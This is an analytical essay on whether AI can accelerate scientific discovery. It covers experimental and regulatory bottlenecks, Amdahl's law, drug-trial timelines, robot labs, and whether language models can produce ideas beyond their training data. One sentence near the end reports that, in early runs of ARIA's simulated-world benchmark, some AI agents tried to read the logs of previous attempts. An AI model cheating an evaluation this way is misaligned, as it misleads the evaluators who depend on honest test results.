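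Their most important point for science is that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials. Such experiments carry risks, and societies are unlikely to let researchers run them much faster just because AI produces more ideas to test. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points out that researchers also spend time waiting for approvals, hiring and training people, and getting papers through peer review. He discusses Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that would take a team weeks or months. But if a three-year project includes three months of such work, doing it instantly makes the project only 9% faster.

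AI developers accept part of this. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science and says the most urgent problem for funders is the coming wave of untested AI-generated ideas. People disagree about how long the bottleneck will last. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Unlike electric motors, which could not help to redesign factories, AI might help to redesign laboratories.

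### A formula for the speed-up

Computer engineers have a formula for this situation, known as Amdahl's law. Let $s$ be the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and let $k$ be how many times faster that part becomes. The rest of the project takes as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+\frac{s}{k}}$$

If AI makes half of the work in a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes $1/(0.5 + 0.05)$, or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

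| Share of the time that AI speeds up | That part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Improving the AI moves a project to the right in the table, where the gains soon become small. Moving down the table brings much larger gains, but requires finding a way to speed up the parts of the project that AI has not yet affected.

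Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, quote a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Under the formula, this tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that AI can't speed up takes no more than a tenth of the time biology takes now, even if everything else becomes instant. At the other extreme, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity across the economy by at most 0.66% over ten years. But Acemoglu left out any effect of AI on the process of science, because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within the decade.

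The formula is easy to misuse because $s$ has to be a share of calendar time, and most studies measure hours of work. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so AI could hardly shorten a test of whether a drug extends its life, unless someone found an earlier sign that the drug was working. But the biologist running the test may spend a few minutes a day on the animals and far longer at a desk, so a study of working hours would suggest that AI could speed up most of the project.

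### What scientists say has changed

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. A scientist who now does in 45 hours what used to take 52 works about 1.16 times as fast.

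About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. We would expect these results if AI speeds up thinking more than testing. But a longer backlog may also mean that AI has produced many ideas that aren't worth testing, in which case the backlog does science little harm.

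Checking AI's output uses up some of the time it saves. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu's figure that 46% of the surveyed scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Although the tools have improved enormously since then, people may be no better at estimating the time they save. *Counting the Bandages* also points out that some "saved" time has only moved to someone else, such as from the writer of a draft to whoever finds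 its mistakes. A seven-hour saving for one scientist could therefore create two extra hours of work for a reviewer.

For these reasons, scientists' optimism is weak evidence about the pace of science as a whole. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed academics on a special ChatGPT plan, and 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that they would finish research tasks faster. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that scientists will finish tasks faster and still expect most discoveries to take about as long as before.

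### An estimate from research sessions

In *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic tried to estimate how much faster science could go. Economists sorted about 207,000 research sessions by task and compared them with how researchers spend their time. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but accounts for only about 12% of sessions. Writing takes up 16% of research time and accounts for 32% of sessions in the ordinary Claude app. Researchers hardly used Claude for the tasks least suited to AI, which included most physical work.

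The economists then modeled how much more science the same budget could produce. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, wide use of today's AI would roughly double output in statistics and computer science and raise it by a factor of 1.41 in chemistry. If AI could do everything except physical work, output would rise 15 to 16 times in the computational fields but only three to four times in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. These figures are scenarios rather than forecasts, and they leave out much of the cost of equipment and materials.

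The formula gives a lower maximum speedup for the laboratory sciences. If 40% of the work can't go any faster, the whole can go at most $1/0.4 = 2.5$ times as fast. Anthropic's model can give a different figure because it measures what a budget buys, and an hour at the bench may cost less than an hour of a senior scientist's time. A laboratory that spends less on analysis can use the savings to hire technicians and run more experiments in parallel, which produces more results each year without making any single experiment faster.

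Popular accounts have overstated how much time AI could save researchers. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) reports that AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the researcher hours in a new project, and equates the median of 38% to nearly two days of a five-day week. But according to the Korean summary, teaching, reviewing and other non-research work take up 63.4% of researchers' time. AI would therefore save the median researcher about 0.7 of a day each week, unless it also took over some of that other work.

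### A drug found with AI still needs trials

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company says it went from choosing the protein to naming a candidate drug in about 18 months, finishing in early 2021. A trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lasted 12 weeks for each patient. Those on the highest dose gained about 98 milliliters of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20.

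These results were promising, but the groups were very small, and regulators need more evidence. Insilico dosed the first patient in its final-stage trial in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well. Approval would then come around 2030, nine years after the company found the molecule. If older methods would have taken four years to find it, AI will have shortened the whole process from 13 years to 10.5, a 1.24-fold speed-up. Finding the molecule instantly would have increased the speed-up only to 1.44-fold.

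The disease itself accounts for some of those nine years. Large trials for lung scarring usually follow patients for about a year, because the damage builds up slowly. Other delays come from raising money, recruiting patients and waiting for regulators. People can shorten these delays considerably, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. Governments paid in advance, companies overlapped stages they normally run in sequence, and tens of thousands of people volunteered quickly.

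Both sides can use this example. It shows that organizations can do in eleven months what normally takes about a decade. But better AI did not save the time, and even in an emergency the design took days while the testing took most of the year. The trial also finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus that researchers could compare the vaccine with a placebo within months. The same comparison would take longer for a disease that develops slowly.

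### More papers on a narrower range of topics

A country could also have far more research without much more progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox" in which the numbers of papers and researchers have grown exponentially but breakthroughs have not kept up. They compare using AI to write more papers with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the queue. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping the number of transistors on a chip growing at its usual rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This suggests that adding researchers, human or artificial, brings diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that experiments are the cause, since useful ideas may be harder to find once people have used the easy ones.

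*AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of AI's effect on what scientists work on. The version *Nature* published in 2026 covers 41.3 million natural science papers. The researchers trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI, then compared these papers and their authors with the rest. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 4.6% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

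Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists toward problems for which plenty of data already exist. This fits the view that experiments set the pace, since someone has to run experiments before a new field has any data to analyze. But the scientists who took up AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the study doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output. Most of the papers that used AI relied on older kinds of machine learning, which need a large dataset for each problem. An LLM can help with a question that has very little data, so it might not narrow science in the same way.

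One comment on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum post summarizing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, similarly objects that the essay deals with the AI of 2025, while the company leaders it criticizes are talking about much more capable future systems. The objection is fair for papers and careless analysis, but a year-long trial takes a year no matter which model designed it.

### Choosing better experiments

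The formula measures how quickly a team can get through a fixed list of experiments, but an AI that chose better experiments could shorten the list. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with many competing hypotheses.

Agrawal and colleagues allow for this by modelling a team's productivity as the product of four numbers, which measure how well it generates questions, generates ideas, designs experiments and carries out tests. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests a year and 5% of them lead to a discovery. If AI doubles the success rate, the laboratory makes ten discoveries a year instead of five, even though the tests are no faster. In this model, better thinking keeps increasing output until every test succeeds, whereas in Amdahl's formula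 it soon stops helping.

Protein design offers some evidence. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the designs bound, compared with the 10% to 15% typical of such projects. At the midpoints of these ranges, a laboratory that wants ten working designs has to test about 35 instead of 80. That saves money and materials, but not necessarily time, because a standard laboratory plate has 96 wells and a technician can test 80 designs together almost as quickly as 35. Better designs save time mainly when each experiment depends on the previous one's result. A protein that binds to its target also needs much more work before it can become a drug.

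Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI could raise that to two in ten, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, although each drug would still take as many years to arrive. Whether science has then "sped up" depends on whether one measures the number of discoveries per year or the time each one takes. Amodei's claim about decades of progress is mainly about the number of discoveries, while rentosertib's slow route is an example of how long one can take.

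### Simulations and robot laboratories

Simulation could replace some experiments. AlphaFold, a network from DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape in minutes, while finding it in a laboratory could take months or years. For that single step, this is close to the "instant" column of the table. Drug companies still have to test whether changing the protein helps patients and whether the drug harms them, because nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to find out.

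Robot laboratories can run the remaining experiments 168 hours a week, compared with a technician's 40, and can start the next round as soon as a model has processed the last result. This could shorten a cycle from weeks to a day if people and paperwork cause most of the delay. Robots can also start more cultures at once, but they can't speed up cells that need three days to grow. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford whose own automated laboratories include fully virtual ones, told Hall that the experiments people can automate so far are mostly in chemistry, that work with animals is much harder, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

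Running experiments faster also doesn't guarantee that knowledge will grow faster. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists reviewed the results and concluded that it had made none. In many cases, the software had analysed the X-ray patterns incorrectly or identified a known compound as a new one. The robots had done months of work in those 17 days, but people took far longer to work out what the samples were.

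AI may help with administrative delays too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of software that reads health records to find suitable patients for a trial, a task that otherwise takes staff a lot of time. The paper predicts that each field will speed up at its own rate, depending on how far researchers can remove such obstacles. This seems more plausible than a single rate for all of science, and it means that rapid progress in mathematics is not a reason to expect the same in medicine.

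### Research on AI itself

AI research doesn't involve cells or patients, so optimists expect it to escape most of these limits. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) cites internal OpenAI figures showing a record number of experiments per active experimenter. If AI can greatly speed up AI research, the resulting systems might find ways around delays in other sciences, for example by designing cheaper robots.

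Experiments in AI research still take time. Large training runs last for weeks or months and tie up chips that other experiments need, and methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones. If researchers spend a third of their time waiting for computing power and AI makes everything else instant, AI research goes at most three times as fast. Developers can raise this limit by choosing experiments more efficiently or finding methods that need less computation. They can also buy more chips, but chip factories and power stations take years to build.

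So this reply works better against a limit of a year than against a limit of a decade. A threefold or fivefold speed-up in AI research, sustained for several years, would produce systems far more capable than today's. Those systems would then face the slow experiments of the other sciences, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would apply to them.

### Speed and ability are different questions

How long experiments take is a separate question from what LLMs can learn. An LLM might understand biology better than any biologist and still have to wait years for the result of a trial, and another might be hopeless at interpreting experiments in a field where each one takes a minute. The slow approval of AI-designed drugs is therefore not evidence that language models are a dead end, nor are AI's proofs in mathematics evidence that medicine will speed up.

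People often confuse limits on ability with the time experiments take. In Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu says that tasks AI may not yet do well are still holding discovery back. That describes a lack of ability, which a better model or robot could fix, whereas the length of a year-long trial is a different kind of constraint. Progress in robotics will reduce a laboratory's backlog if it exists because no robot can handle the mice, but not if it exists because the mice have to grow old.

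The two questions are connected by the choice of experiments. An AI that could reliably tell good hypotheses from bad ones before testing them would learn much more from the same number of slow trials. If that judgment requires the unwritten knowledge Collins describes, an AI without it would choose worse experiments, and their slowness would limit progress more than it has to.

### How to tell whether the bottleneck is moving

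Calendar time is a better measure of whether AI is speeding up discovery than counts of papers or hours saved, which would rise even if discoveries took as long as before. Trial registries record when trials begin and end, so researchers could track how long drugs take to get from a named candidate to a first patient and from there to approval. If AI is removing administrative delays, the gaps between trials should shrink first. The success rate in mid-stage trials, where many drugs turn out not to work, would show whether AI is choosing better candidates.

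Prices would also help show whether experiments set the pace. If ideas have become easier to produce but no easier to test, laboratories should compete harder for the means to test them. Contract laboratories could charge more, queues for shared instruments would lengthen, and technicians' pay would rise relative to that of data analysts. If robots were catching up with the demand for tests, the cost of a standard experiment would fall even as that demand grew.

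Funders could also run an experiment in which laboratories working on similar problems get the best AI models, a robot laboratory, both or neither. After three years, they would count the findings that outside groups had confirmed. If the laboratories with only AI did nearly as well as those with both, better choice of experiments would matter more than the speed of running them. If the AI-only laboratories had long lists of hypotheses but about as many confirmed findings as those with neither, that would be the best evidence yet for the bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to a tollbooth.

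## Can models reach ideas that their training data lack?

Testing ideas faster helps only if some of them are right, and several of the most important ideas in science looked wrong at first to nearly everyone in their fields. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which textbooks said no crystal could produce. He faced years of hostility, and did not win the Nobel Prize for discovering quasicrystals until 2011. Bisht and colleagues argue from this case that a model trained on the literature starts from the field's consensus and would probably have discarded the pattern. Optimists answer that most new ideas combine old ones, and that a language model has been trained on more old ideas than any person could read. They add that a search can go far beyond its starting examples if it has a way to score its results.

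### The straight-A student

Thomas Wolf's *The Einstein AI model*, an essay from March 2025, is the best-known version of the sceptics' complaint. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had always been an excellent student and was shocked to find during his doctorate that he was a mediocre researcher. He could guess what an examiner would ask, but he couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from useless variations on known theories. He thinks language models have the same weakness, in that they fill gaps between things people already know but don't raise the possibility that everyone is wrong. He expects them to be "yes-men on servers" rather than the data center full of geniuses that Amodei predicted.

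Wolf also discusses the usual counterexample, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. The network trained to imitate human players estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play that move. AlphaGo played it because it rated the move highly after search and training against itself, so a system that starts from human examples can go beyond them. Wolf replies that the move was still a top student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go. According to Fortune (2025), he said that inventing such a game would be the bigger challenge, and that the equivalent in science is asking truly original questions.

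Wolf's historical examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. He says that Copernicus put the Sun at the center "despite all his training dataset". But Aristarchus had proposed this about 1,800 years earlier, and Copernicus himself cited ancient writers who thought the Earth moved. Wolf also says that biologists had known CRISPR as a bacterial immune system for 25 years before anyone proposed using it to edit genes. They had known about the repeated DNA sequences for that long, but experiments confirmed the immune function only in 2007. Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer suggested in 2008 that a system for cutting chosen DNA could be useful, and the famous gene-editing paper followed in 2012.

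The ideas and facts that lead to a scientific revolution are often already in print, as minority views or unexplained observations. Language models are trained on these too, along with people's reasons for dismissing them. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a tiny model, with 110 million parameters, that occasionally produced statements about a moving Earth although its training texts put the Earth at the center. Further training on geocentric astronomy made such statements rarer. The paper rightly treats this as inconclusive, since a model that small also produces a lot of nonsense.

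### New facts come with new errors

A language model can in principle write anything, because it gives every token some probability, but the probability of a new idea may be far too small. If a model gives each token of a 50-token statement a probability of 0.3, it will produce the statement about once in $10^{26}$ attempts. If earlier reasoning raises each probability to 0.8, it will take about 70,000 attempts. A person or program must then recognize the right one.

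Models can reach facts they were not given. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on a November 2024 version of a materials database. They then asked for the formulas of materials added to the database later, by September 2025. Both models' original training data ended before these additions. Each question gave the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal without its composition. In a second task, the models had to find a single change to a DNA sequence that would give it a specified activity in three types of human cell. The researchers counted only exact matches, and the models found some in both tasks.

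Both models found more when more of their training examples were one-offs, such as the only material in the training set made from a particular combination of elements. The researchers explain this with a rule from statistics. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species that appear only once in the log. The chance that the next bird will be a new species is then about 20%. Likewise, if a model's training data contain many one-offs and its probabilities match those data, it should assign substantial probability to things it has not seen.

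But not all of these unseen things are true. If a fraction $\gamma$ of a model's plausible new statements are correct, then

$$\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{errors}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$ the model makes one error for each discovery, and at $\gamma = 0.1$ it makes nine. When the researchers tested one of the models on unseen materials from the older database, its discoveries and errors did rise together. Developers who train a model never to go beyond its evidence may therefore stop it from discovering anything.

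These results refute the claim that a model can only repeat its training data. They don't answer Wolf's objection, because the researchers chose the questions and the models filled gaps in a well-studied area with answers that required no concepts new to chemists.

### Does unpredictable mean impossible to automate?

A more sweeping argument would rule out any machine scientist. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out in the 1950s that nobody can predict future knowledge scientifically, because anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. The physicist David Deutsch argues that knowledge grows through bold guesses and criticism, and that data never determine the guesses. Some sceptics conclude that the creation of knowledge cannot be automated because new knowledge is unpredictable.

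Popper was right that we can't predict future discoveries, but that doesn't rule out automating discovery. Automation requires a procedure that produces the result, not knowledge of the result beforehand. A computer can easily find a 1,000-digit prime number that nobody has ever written down, although its programmer could not have said which one it would be. Evolution produced eyes without predicting them, and AlphaGo's developers did not foresee move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. Similarly, an LLM predicts one token at a time but can still produce a paragraph that nobody could have forecast.

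The argument would also rule out too much. Human brains make discoveries, and if a computer could simulate a brain accurately enough, the simulation should make them too. Deutsch accepts this, and argued in a 2012 essay that artificial general intelligence must be possible because computers can simulate any physical process. He objects that researchers are building the wrong kind of program. A simulated scientist's work would count as automation under Karnofsky's definition, which requires only that AI can do the work, though some might reject the word because the simulated scientist would be a creative being.

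Two weaker claims still hold. Nobody can predict which discoveries AI will make and when. And if Deutsch is right that explanations don't come from patterns in data, then training on patterns might fail to produce them, though experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### A model that has never heard of Einstein

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such an experiment at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity. Einstein completed that theory, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as saying. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he wants AI to come up with groundbreaking new conjectures and does not think solving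 an existing one is enough.

The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had the central physical idea in 1907 and soon published it, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. A complete library of physics up to that year would contain both papers. The model could therefore start from Einstein's idea, though it would still have much difficult mathematics to do.

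Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose an earlier date. His model, which he calls Machina Mirabilis or GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from English text written before 1900. 科技日报's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Nature*, describes his attempt to get the model to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He told it about puzzling observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which comes close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It usually failed, imitating the style of old physics without following the argument.

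Even the near miss is weak evidence. George Stokes had argued in the 1890s that X-rays were irregular pulses in the ether, so the model could have picked up the language of pulses from its training text. The elevator experiment already contains the main idea of general relativity. Modern knowledge may also have leaked into the model, because Hla trained it to answer questions using responses that modern language models had written freely, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026).

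The largest attempt so far is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court rulings from before 1931. Hassabis's test would not work on it, because writers in the 1920s often discussed relativity. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing such models on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter and Alan Turing's theoretical computer, but so far they have reported a more modest test. They gave models trained on the old text some examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, and 100 attempts at each of several new problems. The models solved a few. In the best case, talkie turned a program for encoding a cipher into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models do slowly get better at this, but every correct program was a single simple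 line or a small change to an example.

Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency in 1936, the United Nations and the division of Germany leaked into talkie despite a filter meant to remove later knowledge. Luo and colleagues measured such leaks with a quiz on historical events. The version of talkie trained for conversation showed some real knowledge of 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. Even at that low rate, a single stray encyclopedia article on relativity could ruin Hassabis's test. In their own model, TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues traced knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running series of volumes, all of which the library catalog had dated to the series' first year.

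### Why these failures show so little

A model may fail to discover relativity simply because it is bad at physics. Luo and colleagues gave several historical and modern models easy multiple-choice questions from school science tests, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
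| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the historical models because some questions assume modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that removing such questions from their own tests roughly halved the gap between talkie and a modern twin of the same design. Still, nobody would expect a model at the level of GPT-2 to derive general relativity, even if it had read a textbook on it. A useful control would be a modern model of the same size that has read the theory. If that model also cannot reconstruct the argument for the theory, the historical model's failure doesn't show whether models can reach ideas that their training data lack.

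Training a much larger historical model would require text that has been lost or was never written. At 20 tokens per parameter, 260 billion tokens are the right amount for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is talkie's size. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Four passes through a trillion tokens would still come to only about a ninth of what Qwen3 trained on. Using a modern model to write more text in the old style would introduce the later knowledge that the test must exclude.

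Much of the surviving text is also in poor condition. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine scans as from human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Very little of the text is about physics. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training data, though some of its books also cover science. All three historical models learned mainly or entirely from English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he relied on wrote in German.

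Reinforcement learning might make up for some of this. Developers could train a historical model on thousands of problems in algebra and geometry that a mathematician in 1900 could have solved, with a computer checking the answers. The model would get better at reasoning without reading anything new, provided the choice of problems didn't hint at later physics.

### Choosing the axioms

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that more reasoning power would not be enough for LLMs to produce new theories. Tom Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, uses three terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks LLMs are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces a new theory's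 axioms.

His evidence is the history of general relativity. Newton's theory had no serious conflict with the data. The one known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory allowed. Astronomers attributed this to an unseen planet called Vulcan, much as they had correctly attributed the motion of Uranus to Neptune. A system that improves theories by reducing their errors would have found almost no error to reduce, and would probably have added Vulcan. Most of the measurements that confirmed Einstein's theory came after he proposed it.

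Einstein began with an imagined experience. A person falling from a roof feels no weight, and a person in an elevator that accelerates through empty space sees dropped objects fall to the floor as if gravity pulled them. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. From 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with the mathematics of curved spaces. In 1913 the two came very close to the right equations but rejected them, because a mistaken assumption about static fields made it seem that they did not reduce to Newton's law. Einstein needed two more years to reach

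$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_{ik}R = -\kappa\,T_{ik}$$

where the left side describes the curvature of space and time and the right side the matter and energy that cause it. Zahavy thinks that a modern LLM could plausibly have done this later work if someone had given it Einstein's physical assumptions, and might have caught the mistake by dropping assumptions one at a time. On his account, it could not have supplied the assumptions, because Einstein got them by mentally simulating physical sensations. He therefore recommends world models that an AI can act in, much as LeCun does.

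Zahavy is persuasive that fitting data better would not have led to general relativity. His claim that the first step needs something like a body is much weaker. For an object falling in a uniform field of strength $g$,

$$m_i\,\ddot{x} = m_g\,g$$

where $m_i$ measures how strongly the object resists acceleration and $m_g$ how strongly gravity pulls it. Experiments had shown that the two agree to about one part in a billion, so they cancel. An observer who falls too will measure $x' = x - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, and then $\ddot{x}' = 0$, so gravity has vanished. Any physicist since Newton could have written this down. Einstein's achievement was to decide that a coincidence everyone knew about needed an explanation, and it isn't obvious that this decision requires having felt an elevator move.

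Zahavy also concedes that AI could have noticed the conflict that motivated Einstein. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which is hard to reconcile with special relativity. Other physicists saw the conflict, and Gunnar Nordström published a simpler relativistic theory of gravity in 1912. His theory predicts that the Sun does not bend starlight, so the eclipse measurements of 1919 counted against it. An AI could propose many such sets of axioms, work out their consequences and identify observations that would distinguish them. That would turn part of the "jump" into a search, although someone would still have to come up with axioms worth testing.

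Zahavy's paper reports no experiment on a language model, and one of its examples counts against its claim that LLMs can't do abduction. He says that the puzzles in a benchmark called ARC, which show a few examples of a hidden rule, require an abductive leap. An early version of OpenAI's o3 solved about 88% of a set of them in December 2024. He would answer that these puzzles don't involve the physical simulation that Einstein relied on, but that would narrow his claim to one kind of abduction.

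According to 科技日报, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, considers AI's May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance. He says it introduced some small new abstractions but still drew together ideas from the existing literature.

### Twelve models with similar ideas

If models lean toward consensus, different models should produce similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues tested this with 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They gave each model 102 recent papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 from *PLOS Biology*, and asked it ten times per paper for a new hypothesis that would extend the work. They then converted the answers to embeddings and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical.

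| Hypotheses compared | Materials | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, different companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Switching to another company's model therefore added only a little variety. The researchers also estimated that, for the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, while one hypothesis from each of ten models contained 3.6 in total. The measure undercounts distinct ideas, since even ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5, but the gain from using more models was still small.

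The experiment had no human comparison, so it doesn't show that scientists would have done better. People who read the same paper may also think of the same next step. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The models also answered each request without seeing their earlier answers, and most had little time to reason. Asking one model for ten different hypotheses might have produced more variety. But other evidence also suggests that models repeat ideas. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics and found only about 200 distinct ones per topic. Expert reviewers nevertheless rated a selection of the AI's ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers, so a model can be more original than one person and still produce less variety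 than a whole field.

Bisht and colleagues suspect that preference training contributes to this. People who rate a model's answers tend to favor what is familiar and agrees with their own beliefs. In theory, the training changes the probability of an answer $y$ from $\pi_0(y)$ to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the raters' score and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its original behavior. Suppose a model would propose a familiar hypothesis 60% of the time, a less familiar one 30% and a strange one 10%. If $r/\beta$ is 2, 1 and 0 for the three, their shares become 83%, 15% and 2%. The strange idea has gone from one answer in ten to about one in fifty, although nobody judged it to be false.

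The same formula would favor strange ideas if the raters did, so the problem lies in what people reward, which developers could change. Bisht and colleagues point out that critic agents would not fix it, because they only choose among ideas that the model has already produced. But the researchers say only that their results are "consistent with" this explanation. The models also share most of their training text, which alone could make their ideas similar. Repeating the experiment on open models before and after preference training would separate the two causes. If the models' ideas were just as similar before preference training, the cause would be the literature itself, including the failures that it leaves out.

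### Designing a decisive test

Historical models are too weak for the test, and the best current models already know the answers. Disguising the history doesn't solve this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the known facts. One pair was Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, which share the same equations. Over five pairs, two of them invented, the model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with neutral labels, which is no better than chance. Its accuracy on the relativity pair stayed at 100% because it could recognize the factor $1/\sqrt{1-v^2}$ under any labels.

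Testing models in an invented world avoids both problems, because the best current models can take part and no book contains the answers. ARIA, a British government research agency, has built a benchmark in which agents investigate simulated worlds and try to work out their hidden rules (ARIA, 2026). Cheating is still possible, and in early runs some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts.

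To test Wolf's complaint, researchers could add a library to such a world. Its textbooks would present a theory that is wrong but fits nearly every measurement, and its experts would have a plausible explanation for the one anomaly, as astronomers had with Vulcan. Researchers would tell the agent only to extend the field, then see whether it doubted the textbooks without a hint and whether its replacement theory correctly predicted something that nobody in that world had measured. The textbooks should be right in half of the worlds, because otherwise a model that rejects every consensus would pass.

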